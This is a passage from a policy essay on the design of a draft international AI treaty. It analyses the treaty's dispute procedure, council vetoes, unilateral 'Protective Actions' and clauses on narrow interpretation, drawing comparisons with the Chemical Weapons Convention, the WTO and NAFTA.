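Any Party can start a dispute. The accused Party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the council can ask the technical body for documents, hold closed sessions and decide whether there was a violation. It can then require more monitoring, make a Party give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

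Scher and colleagues based this process on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. A deadline ensures a reply, but the reply may not answer the question. On October 5, 2021, Britain and 44 other states used the convention's procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. According to Jakob, Russia responded with questions of its own, and each side found the other's replies insufficient.

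If China complains about the American university and the five days produce nothing useful, the council has to decide, and the United States can refuse to find itself in violation. The draft doesn't require a member to step aside. It also doesn't define "proactive", so China could argue that ruling on a complaint is reactive and needs no consensus. But the draft provides no other way to vote. Even a challenge inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both members.

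China could still act, because the draft lets any Party with credible evidence take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against prohibited development as a last resort. The council would review the action afterwards, but China could veto a finding that it had gone too far. Each power could therefore decide for itself whether its own conduct was acceptable and whether to act against the other.

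The argument for this arrangement is that neither power would join a treaty that let others outvote it on its own security. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary to protect itself, and they hope the short deadlines will persuade Parties to wait for a ruling. This is a fair account of the politics, but the process helps least in the dispute most likely to lead to war.

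Making the accused member abstain wouldn't help while the council has only two members, because the accuser would decide alone, but it might help with nine. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both sides from the vote on a challenge inspection, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. An AI treaty could apply the same default to rulings. A panel like the claims tribunal, on which neither power has a majority, would have ten days to decide, and its ruling would stand unless three quarters of the council rejected it.

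The disputed project could pause while the panel worked. A government might then file complaints just to slow a competitor, so the treaty would need to limit the number of complaints, as the MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

### Keeping the interpreter within a narrow mandate

States that accept an outside interpreter will worry about how it reads the treaty. The interpreter needs some flexibility to apply old words to new technology, which an article in Just Security calls "evolutionary interpretation". But that flexibility could gradually turn a treaty about extinction into one about AI in general. In the MIRI draft, the technical division that clarifies the boundaries of restricted research can also propose changing them, which makes it harder to tell whether it is explaining a rule or writing a new one.

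Express exclusions are the simplest safeguard. A treaty could state that it doesn't cover copyright, employment, defamation or the content of political speech. Excluding clearly defined subjects like these works better than excluding activities by purpose, such as "safety research", because somebody has to decide which activities qualify. The whaling case, for example, was a dispute over an exception for scientific research.

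The treaty could also require a narrow reading in cases of doubt. The statute of the International Criminal Court does this for its definitions of crimes, which judges must construe strictly and, if ambiguous, in favour of the accused. A similar rule for AI should distinguish between bans and lighter duties. A hypothetical version might read:

> If doubt remains after applying Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention, the prohibitions in this treaty do not apply to the disputed activity, but any duty to report it or admit inspectors still applies.

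This would let the American university continue its work while inspectors watched for signs that the work mattered more than expected. However, developers would deliberately look for doubtful cases, and the Parties would have to close those gaps by changing the text. That is slower than a bold ruling but leaves the decision with governments.

Such a clause can't enforce itself. World Trade Organization rules prohibit judges from adding to members' obligations, but the United States complained for years that the organisation's appeals body was doing so. The United States blocked new appointments until December 2019, when too few judges remained to hear an appeal. A less destructive remedy is to let governments correct an interpretation. In 2001, the three members of the North American Free Trade Agreement issued a note that narrowed how arbitrators could read a clause protecting investors.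 But all three had to agree, and China and the United States might not agree on how to correct a reading of an AI treaty.

Developers also need protection, preferably before they spend any money. In the European Union, an importer can ask a customs office how it will classify a product, and the answer normally binds customs authorities throughout the EU for three years. Under an AI treaty, a developer could describe a planned project and receive a ruling within, say, 14 days on whether the definition covers it. The ruling would bind every Party for that project unless the developer had left out something important. A single international office should issue the rulings, because developers would otherwise apply to whichever country was most lenient.

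The MIRI draft requires its research division to respond to researchers' questions about what is restricted. But the draft sets no deadline, and it doesn't protect a researcher who relies on an answer that the division later changes or a council member vetoes.

The need to protect secrets would discourage requests for rulings. A company that wanted a ruling on a new training method would have to explain the method to an office with Chinese and American staff. The office could publish its reasoning without the technical details and restrict each file to a few named officials. That might reassure a university, but a company with a method worth billions of dollars would probably rather interpret the treaty's wording itself and risk being wrong.
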